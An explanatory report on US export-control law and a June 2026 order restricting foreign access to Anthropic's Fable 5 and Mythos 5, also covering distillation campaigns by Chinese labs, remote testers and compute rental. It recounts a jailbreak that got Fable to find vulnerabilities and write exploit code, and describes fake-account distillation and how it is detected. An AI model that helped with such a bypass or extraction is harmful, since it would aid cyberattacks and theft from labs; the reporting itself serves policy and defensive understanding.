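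Employers also have to consider the rule before many foreign employees arrive. In the petition form for an H-1B visa, the company must certify that it has reviewed the EAR and the ITAR and state whether it needs a licence to release technology to that worker. This gives the government a record of the company's decision. No such form exists for a tourist or business visitor who comes to a meeting, so the company's decision about that visitor may not be written down.

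Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil penalty is up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Each release can be a separate violation, so a company that misclassifies a file and then discusses it with a foreign engineer every week for two years may face a far larger penalty than one that shows it to a visitor once.

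In the best-known criminal case, prosecutors used the arms-export rules to charge J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee. Roth worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas, and gave graduate students from China and Iran access to its technical data. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in 2009. The students worked with him openly, and the prosecution did not depend on either of them having stolen anything.

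### Rules in other countries

Most of America's allies control the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, but they differ on whether a conversation at home can be an export.

| Jurisdiction | Does telling a foreigner at home need an export licence? | Does length of stay matter? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Generally not, except for some transfers linked to weapons of mass destruction | Not as such |
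| European Union | Generally not, but some technical help to visitors does if it has a weapons-related use | Yes, the rule on technical help concerns people who are in the EU temporarily |
| Japan | Yes, for people who count as non-residents and for some residents with ties to foreign governments | Yes, people normally become residents after six months or on taking a job in Japan |
| Australia | Yes, for listed technology, with exemptions for citizens of many partner countries | Not as such |

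Britain relies more on immigration checks. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects need security clearance before they can get a visa. A British laboratory can then generally discuss controlled technology with them on its premises, but may need an export licence to email them the same material while they are visiting home.

Australia's system is closest to the American one. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 made it an offence to supply listed technology to certain foreign persons inside Australia without a permit, and the government began enforcing the offence in March 2025.

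Japan used to rely almost entirely on residence, so discussing controlled technology with a Chinese researcher might have required a licence during their first six months in the country but not afterwards. Someone working for a foreign government could therefore avoid the requirement by waiting. In May 2022 Japan extended it to residents under strong foreign influence, for example those who take instructions from a foreign government or receive a large part of their income from one. A Japanese company now has to ask about those ties no matter how long the person has lived in the country.

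## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign persons everywhere, including engineers who had helped build the models and new users in Canada. Unlike the ordinary deemed-export rule, it applied regardless of what a file contained or which country the reader came from.

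The department lifted the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked many cybersecurity requests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

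On 2 June, a week before the launch, the White House issued an executive order inviting AI developers to submit new models for government review. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the review was voluntary, could last up to 30 days and focused on cyber capabilities and other national-security concerns. The order expressly said that it created no mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent one company a letter imposing a licence requirement.

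Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, citing a New York Times account, reports that the White House had given executives less than 90 minutes to remove the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026).

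The order covered sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the order used the export regulations' definition of "foreign person", which excludes green-card holders, although some press reports said that only US citizens could keep their access. This difference had little practical effect on customers, because Anthropic could not reliably check their nationality in real time and turned both models off for everyone.

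On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes. The letter ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Diversion* means an item reaches someone the government did not intend to have it.

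The second letter did not mention Fable 5. Read literally, it let Anthropic's foreign engineers use Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, while they still needed a licence for Fable 5, the one designed for the public.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 initially returned only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones.

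### How dangerous the bypass was

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused.

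Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, even its older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, keeping Fable from foreigners protected very little, since a Chinese hacker could get the same help from a Chinese model.

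Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also had outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to HEAL Security, while NDTV puts the number above 150. Anthropic also says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that the company's safeguards were extremely strong.

The government still had reason to worry about what a more serious jailbreak might expose. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Outsiders had found a minor bypass within days of the launch, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

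That was a reason to withdraw Fable until Anthropic improved it, but a weak reason for a rule about foreigners, because a jailbreak works just as well for criminals in the United States. Export law gives the Commerce Department power over foreign access but generally not over what Americans use at home. The order also cut off Americans, but only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals.

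The nationality rule makes more sense if the government was also worried about China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported, based on a single unnamed source, that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Semafor later described American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. According to NDTV, managers first told some Anthropic staff that the reason was that foreign companies could gain access to the models, and other staff later heard that it was a security flaw.

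Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. This looks like unequal treatment, although the Amazon report was about Fable, not those models.

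Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but that also stops harmless programming requests more often. It also promised to give the government expanded early access to powerful new models, assign staff to work with government evaluators and provide computing power for government research.

### The two legal grounds

The Commerce Department used an *is-informed letter*, in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for named exports without publishing a general rule. BIS had already used such letters to restrict sales of Nvidia's chips to China. The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this use of them was new.

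Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve a military-intelligence end use or reach a military-intelligence end user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

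According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself as the controlled item. The AI Diffusion Rule had listed only model weights. The letter also did not identify which product the models were needed to develop, produce or use, as the definition of technology requires.

The department also treated access to the model as an export of it, although BIS had said in earlier opinions that using software remotely was not an export. Users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review expects the government to reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to release. It finds this unconvincing because the EAR exempt compiled programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation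 should be treated differently.

Access might still count as a release if individual answers contain controlled technology. Khawam and Schnabel make this argument about employees, and Rozenshtein applies it to this order. But the letter required a licence for the models as a whole, even for someone who only wanted help with an essay.

The order's geographic reach is the hardest part to reconcile with section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in named countries. The order used it to require licences for people in every country, including Canada and Britain. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". The government could argue that a limit on China alone would not work because Chinese users disguise their location.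 That might justify strict identity checks on foreign customers, but it would not explain why an employee whom Anthropic had interviewed and hired in California needed a licence.

The government may also have skipped the interagency review and public notice that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick on 18 June whether his department had completed both (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked what facts supported the military-intelligence finding and whether unrestricted models had the same capabilities.

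Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic had a possible defence under an exemption for software that is already widely available. The exemption does not clearly apply to Fable, because users never received a copy of the software. But if answering questions counts as releasing a model, as the government's position implies, Anthropic had arguably released Fable widely to the public before the order. This defence would not help with Mythos, which only selected partners could use.

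Assessments of the order's legality differ partly because some predate the letter's publication. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review, writing after publication, called the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Legion makes software for litigators and is based in the United States, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It said losing Fable had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he was worried the government could do the same to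 another company, such as OpenAI.

Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that it went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from government restrictions. But that protection is in a different statute from the ones the Commerce Department had cited, which weakened the argument.

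Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether access to a model is an export. If the Commerce Department sends another lab a similar letter, that lab will have lawyers' analyses but no judgment from this case to rely on.

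### One rule for engineers and subscribers

The table shows when each group needed a licence under the two letters. But Anthropic had turned the models off for its customers, including those who needed no licence.

| Person | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign engineer at Anthropic, for any length of time | Both models | Fable 5 | Neither |
| Foreign employee of an approved organisation | Both models | Fable 5 | Neither |
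| Foreign subscriber abroad | Both models | Both models | Neither |
| Green-card holder in the United States | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The first letter applied the same rule to embedded access and remote use, although only an engineer inside the lab could have copied the weights. The legal case for restricting the engineer's access was also much stronger, because both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review regard weights as technology that someone can release.

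Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the June order made no allowance for foreign nationals who held permanent jobs. Rozenshtein warned that excluding foreign employees might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

The second letter again distinguished insiders from the public, based on which organisations the government trusted. A foreign engineer hired by Anthropic on 25 June could use Mythos the next day, while a researcher at an unlisted British company still needed a licence, however long she had worked with the model. The exemption covered whole workforces, and the passages that Semafor published do not require a check on each foreign employee.

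A similar order against Google or OpenAI would not have affected Linwei Ding or Abdulrahman Alfozan, who both had green cards.

### The reported plan to bar foreign staff

The order alarmed other labs partly because the government had reportedly considered a broader restriction. According to a report by The Information, summarised by Just Security, officials had floated a ban on access to frontier models for foreign employees at American labs, but industry objections kept it out of the executive order of 2 June. If that account is right, the Anthropic letter applied to one company a restriction that the White House had left out of its general policy ten days earlier.

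The reported proposal does not show that the letter was the first step in carrying it out. The letter covered customers as well as staff and followed a specific complaint about Fable, and its Mythos restriction stopped applying to Anthropic's employees after two weeks. The government had also signaled a different approach in early June, when a presidential memorandum offered labs help with vetting their personnel.

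The June rule would have been far more disruptive if it had applied to every lab. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* goes too far in suggesting that this might make developing frontier models illegal because so many foreigners work on them. A lab could apply for licences, though it would need a great many at once.

Later reports describe the government paying more attention to which models companies release. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In August, White House officials told AI companies that they planned to review only certain types of models for security risks, according to *White House readies AI framework to review security risks*, a New York Times story in The San Juan Daily Star. That plan does not settle who may work on the models, and Just Security warns that the government could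 still send any lab a similar letter about a future model.

A second order might also be easier to carry out. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can separate users on that basis, it could cut off foreign persons and keep the model available to Americans. In June, American customers lost access too, which gave them a reason to object.

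## Whether using a model from a distance counts as access

The June 2026 order treated Anthropic's foreign engineers and foreign subscribers alike, although they could learn very different things about the models. An engineer working from Toronto, as far away as a subscriber there, could still open most of what a colleague in the office could, so distance doesn't explain the difference.

### Four kinds of remote access

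Most people use a frontier model through a public interface, either a chat page or an API, which lets a customer's own programs send requests. They see the model's answers and sometimes a summary of its reasoning. Someone working inside the lab can also find out how the model was trained and which methods failed. A remote user is more exposed than the lab in one respect, because every request passes through the lab's servers.

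Labs sometimes give selected partners a model that the public can't use, or a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A partner learns early what the model can do and can get answers that the public version would refuse, but still doesn't see how the lab made it. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company has seen no attempts by Chinese labs to copy Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, while its generally available models came under heavy attack. A short list of known partners may have discouraged such attempts. Copying by a partner might also look like the heavy use Anthropic expects.

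Someone who holds a model's weights on their own machine no longer depends on the lab to use it. They can remove the model's safeguards and study its internal workings, and the lab cannot log or stop this. Developers of open-weight models accept this when they publish the weights. A closed model's weights leave the lab only through theft or a deliberate transfer, and whoever holds them still lacks the lab's records and experience.

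An employee who logs in from abroad keeps nearly everything that makes an insider valuable, including the code, the experiments and colleagues who answer questions. They mainly miss whiteboards and corridor conversations. Legal restrictions can be stricter for them than for a colleague in the office, because opening a controlled chip file from Shanghai is an ordinary export, and neither a green card nor the exclusion for deemed exports exempts it.

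### The cloud opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

Before June 2026, companies had good reason to think that selling remote use of software was not an export. BIS had considered the question in three advisory opinions, which are letters to companies that ask how the export rules apply to their plans.

The earliest guidance dealt with rented computing capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a provider that only lets customers run programs on its machines ships them no goods, software or technology. It concluded that the service is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and that the provider need not ask customers their nationality. If a customer abroad produces controlled data on those machines and exports it, the provider is not the exporter.

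BIS limited the general rule in ways that matter more for AI than they did for rented servers. Manuals, instructions or consulting that help a customer use the service can be controlled technology if they aren't public. A provider also needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile projects, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. "Knows" includes being aware of a high probability that it will, so a lab that saw a customer using its model to design such a weapon could not rely on the general rule.

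The second opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 11 January 2011), concerned the people who maintain the servers. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011), a cloud provider does not become a "deemed exporter" by employing foreign IT staff, even if customers keep controlled files on its machines. The customer remains responsible, so an AI lab that stores sensitive chip designs with a cloud company can't assume that export law requires the company to check who its administrators are.

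The third case is the most similar to using a chatbot. A company asked about an online store where customers use an application on the seller's server instead of downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security found in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that this was not an export of software, because the foreign user only sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. It therefore saw no basis for requiring a licence, even when the user was a foreign government and the application was encryption software whose download might have needed one.

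Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that this distinction is odd from the user's side, since someone abroad who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it just as they would a copy installed at home. For AI models, though, where the software runs makes a large practical difference, because a lab can monitor remote users, refuse their requests or close their accounts, but can do none of that once they have a copy.

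The 2014 letter also includes the reservation that there "may be export of technology in this context". In 2014 that probably meant technical files passing through an ordinary program. For language models, it leaves room for Khawam and Schnabel's argument that a model's answer can itself be controlled technology.

These opinions have lost some, but not all, of their authority. The June letter to Anthropic contradicts them, but it bound only one company and no court ruled on it. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the bureau's website at the end of June, and that Congress would hardly need the pending Remote Access Security Act if BIS already had this power. But an advisory opinion covers only the facts in the request, and the 2009 letter warns that different facts may lead to different obligations. The opinions also represent only BIS's position, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2013)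 noted, so the State Department could take another view of weapons data.

A lab that only answers API requests faces the least risk under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The risk is higher if it sends engineers to help a foreign customer adapt a model, because National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) lists consulting and instructions as ways a cloud company can unwittingly trigger the EAR.

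### How small contacts add up

Distillation is the main reason to worry about people who can see only a model's answers. A developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model and saves the replies. It then trains a "student" model by adjusting its weights to make the teacher's replies more probable. Replies that include reasoning are more useful than answers alone because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the developer can use those grades to guide further training.

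Labs routinely make cheaper versions of their own models through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The lab can see the probability the existing model gave to every possible next word, while a customer usually sees only the resulting text. An outsider therefore gets less information from each answer and has to collect more of them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly used proxy services, which resell access and replace each banned account with a new one. In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic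 claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The 25,000 accounts produced 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

That is only about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is what a busy office worker might have, so a reviewer who looked at one account might find nothing wrong. Anthropic says it recognises these campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt.

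Its September report named seven Chinese labs.

| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
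| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | |

The figures cover periods that differ too much to rank the labs, and the September figure for Alibaba overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, more than any person types, although a programming tool that calls the model automatically might make that many.

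The counts also overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its replies. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

This relaying also exposed the customers, so a remote user can end up revealing more to a lab than they learn from it. One user, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, thought he was asking Moonshot's model to analyse surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu, but the request went to an American company.

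Export law has no good way to count this kind of use. The deemed-export rule applies to each release of controlled technology separately, and an answer to a programming question normally contains none, so 28.8 million such answers don't add up to an export. Fortune (2026) reported that current controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The accounts broke Anthropic's terms of service, and using stolen credit cards is a crime, but a Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. He thinks this is why the American companies lobbied instead of suing.

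### What the US government alleges and how China replies

OpenAI made similar accusations in a 12 February letter to the House committee on China. It said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs and that Chinese firms used third-party routers to get around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

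The government took up the complaint in April, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memo on "industrial-scale" campaigns, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).

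On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listing the American models that each had allegedly targeted. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as writing that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement—" of these companies' strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies described the campaigns as running "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that Beijing ordered them.

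According to Caixin Global, the agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June order, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That left little time, though it might have been enough to gather examples for the last stage of training. Anthropic says the vast majority of Moonshot's relayed requests went to its Opus models.

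None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, but the Chinese government has responded. After the advisory, the Commerce Ministry called the accusations "groundless" and a pretext for an industrial monopoly, according to Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance.

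China's Ministry of Commerce had already answered the claims about Kimi K3 in the summer. In a note on its translation of the ministry's statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the Georgetown think tank CSET observes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is common in both countries. Both statements could be true, but a company that had not distilled American models would have less need of the second argument.

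The charge of double standards is harder to dismiss because, as Computer Weekly points out, many people accuse the American labs themselves of training on other people's work without permission. But these campaigns used fake accounts and stolen cards, which sets them apart from collecting text on the open web.

### How much ability passes through the answers

Anthropic says its own research shows that distillation significantly improves reasoning and programming with fewer exchanges than these labs collected. The best public support for this claim comes from DeepSeek, one of the accused labs. In its 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek reported that training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples made with R1 greatly improved their reasoning. DeepSeek was copying its own model under ideal conditions, so an outsider should expect smaller gains from the same number of examples. Even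 so, the paper suggests that a campaign with tens of millions of exchanges could matter, while the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek in February look modest.

It is much less clear how far Chinese labs depend on distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the published figures measure attacks on Claude and don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and is no defender of China, told reporters that theft by distillation was "part of the reason" for Chinese labs' rapid progress, according to Just Security. That is weaker than the agencies' description of it as "core".

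To settle the matter, someone would have to train the same student model with and without the copied answers and compare the results. The accused labs could do that, but they have no reason to publish the results. The gap between the best models doesn't settle it either, because a lab that relies on copied answers and a competent lab with too few chips would both lag by some months. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek has said that its V4 model trails the frontier by roughly three to six months.

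The parties to this argument also have money at stake. Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them, because copying at scale takes advanced chips. Caixin Global reports that on 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urging policymakers not to confuse distillation with theft. Nvidia sells the chips, and Meta releases open models and openly uses distillation to train them. The signatories want the government to pursue unlawful extraction with targeted rules that don't restrict distillation itself, and they do not claim in the letter that the fake accounts were legitimate.

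Unlike a stolen file, this leak, whatever its size, extends to new models as the lab releases them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. A thief with last year's weights would have had to break in again to get the new model. But the lab can cut off a remote user at any time, and each improvement in detection makes further answers more expensive to collect.

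### Outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute, part of a foreign government, tests American models before their release. Its staff look for the abilities that the labs try to keep from the public, and they can do much of this from London. To find out whether a model would help with a cyberattack, testers mainly need a version without the usual safeguards and permission to send it many requests. They don't need the weights to learn how the model behaves after further training, because the lab can do the training and give them access to the result.

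Remote testing is more useful for checking what a lab's model can do than for checking what the lab does. Finding out whether a company skipped a safety test or ignored a bad result requires reading internal records and talking to staff. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to bring in embedded third-party evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. If these evaluators stay for months and can open internal systems, they will fully count as having embedded access, even though someone else pays their salaries.

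That independence creates a security risk. An evaluator who works at one lab this year and at its competitor the next could reveal in a single sentence, perhaps unintentionally, that a method had failed.

Export rules treat the remote tester in London much like any other API user. Under the 2014 opinion, using the model exports no software. An answer might still contain controlled technology, as in a lab's own safety tests, and would then be an export to Britain, which requires a licence less often than exports to most countries. If a British tester then showed the answer to a colleague of another nationality, this could count as a *deemed reexport*, a release in one foreign country to a citizen of another. The first June letter would have overridden all of this.

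An embedded evaluator who is a foreign person comes under the deemed-export rule, as an employee would. The lab would probably have to get any licence needed. *Advisory Opinion on Deemed Export Licenses and Third Party Placements* (2011) describes a similar case in which a staffing company placed a foreign worker with a client. BIS put the responsibility on the client because the client controlled the technology the worker would see.

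In another opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that if a company abroad already has a licence to receive a technology, its permanent and regular employees can also receive it during a temporary posting in the United States without a separate licence. A foreign testing organisation with such a licence might use this to send its own staff to a lab, but a freelancer hired for one evaluation would not qualify. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for permanent employees similarly favours people with a longer connection to their employer.

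### Staff whom the lab never meets

A remote worker can become an insider without ever entering the building. Anthropic warned investors about applicants with false identities, without saying who they were. The best-known schemes are North Korean. US prosecutors have described how IT workers abroad use an American's identity to get a job, while an accomplice in the United States receives the company laptop and keeps it running at home. To the employer, every login seems to come from an American address.

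Such a worker has an employee's account, and the company believes the nationality they claim, so nobody thinks of applying for a licence. Requiring new staff to appear in person with their documents would prevent the simplest version of this deception, but it wouldn't help with people who give their real identity and come under pressure later. According to Constantin, the same filing warns that state-backed actors and competitors could put such pressure on staff after they join. Employees who live in the country applying the pressure are probably easier to reach.

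A company can also let people abroad act on a system without giving them a login. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers could not enter the systems themselves. They told "digital escorts", American staff with security clearances, which commands to run, and the escorts typed them in. Many escorts knew much less about the technology than the engineers did, so they could not reliably tell a repair from an attack. Within days, Microsoft said it would stop using China-based teams for this work.

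ProPublica did not show that any of the engineers had done harm. The weakness was in the supervision, which satisfied a rule about who may enter commands without ensuring that the supervisor understood them. The Department of Energy's written rules avoid this mistake by requiring a foreign guest's host to understand the guest's work. An AI lab that lets a contractor abroad debug its servers through a local employee would need the same requirement, because commands the employee doesn't understand could copy weights or weaken a safeguard as easily as they could fix a fault.

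### Which features of embedded access survive at a distance

| What an insider can do | Public user | Partner with a restricted model | Holder of the weights | Employee abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Come back for months | Yes, until the lab closes the account | Yes, while the agreement lasts | Yes, and the lab can't stop it | Yes |
| Copy in bulk | Answers | Answers, including some the public can't get | Already has the model | Any file the account can open |
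| See unpublished methods and results | No | Only what the lab explains | No, but can study the model | Yes |
| Learn skills from colleagues | No | A little, if lab staff help | No | Much of it |
| Change the lab's systems | No | No | No, only their own copy | Yes, within their permissions |

Time matters for a public user mainly because it allows them to collect more answers, and they can collect the same number in less time by opening more accounts. A lab would therefore learn little from an account's age, and would do better to estimate how many answers the same organisation has received across all its accounts, including those under different names.

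Remote users can also ask a model a question, try out the answer and ask again when it fails. In 1976, the Pentagon's advisers considered this kind of exchange the mark of an effective transfer. Alibaba allegedly used Claude this way to build training environments and research model designs, in addition to copying its answers. A competent engineer can learn a great deal about AI research from a model. But the model's answers draw on its training, which presumably doesn't include the experiment that Anthropic's staff abandoned last week. An employee logging in from Toronto may be able to read about that experiment in a shared folder that subscribers can't open.

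## Renting computing power from abroad

A company in Shanghai can rent a thousand AI chips in Malaysia and run its work on them without seeing any controlled technology, so the deemed-export rule barely applies. In 2009 BIS reasoned that selling computing capacity was not any other kind of export either. But the company can use the rented chips to train a model, and the United States restricts chip sales to China largely to stop Chinese companies from training powerful ones.

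Rented computing power is also easier to measure than other kinds of access. A data centre's bill shows how many chips a customer used and for how long, while a lab can't measure how much skill an engineer has picked up.

### How much training a rental buys

Engineers count the computing effort behind a model in *FLOP*, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. For a rental, the total is:

chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

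Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. *Utilisation* is the share of this top speed that goes into useful work. Chips in a large training run often wait for data from memory or from each other, so 40 percent is a reasonable assumption. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a server with eight H100s does this much in one day:

8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP

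The table repeats the sum for larger rentals. The costs assume a price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Rental | Computing effort (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 chips for one day | 2.8 × 10^20 | About $400 |
| 10,000 chips for one day | 3.5 × 10^23 | $480,000 |
| 1,000 chips for 90 days | 3.1 × 10^24 | $4.3 million |
| 700 chips for one year | 8.8 × 10^24 | $12 million |
| 32,000 chips for 90 days | 1.0 × 10^26 | $138 million |

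The last row reaches the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. The eight-chip server would need almost a thousand years to reach that level.

In the formula, 1,000 chips for 90 days equal 90,000 chips for one day. Real projects can't trade chips for time so freely, because a run on too many chips loses time to communication between them, and a run that lasts for years produces a model that is already out of date. Within those limits, the length of a rental means little without the number of chips.

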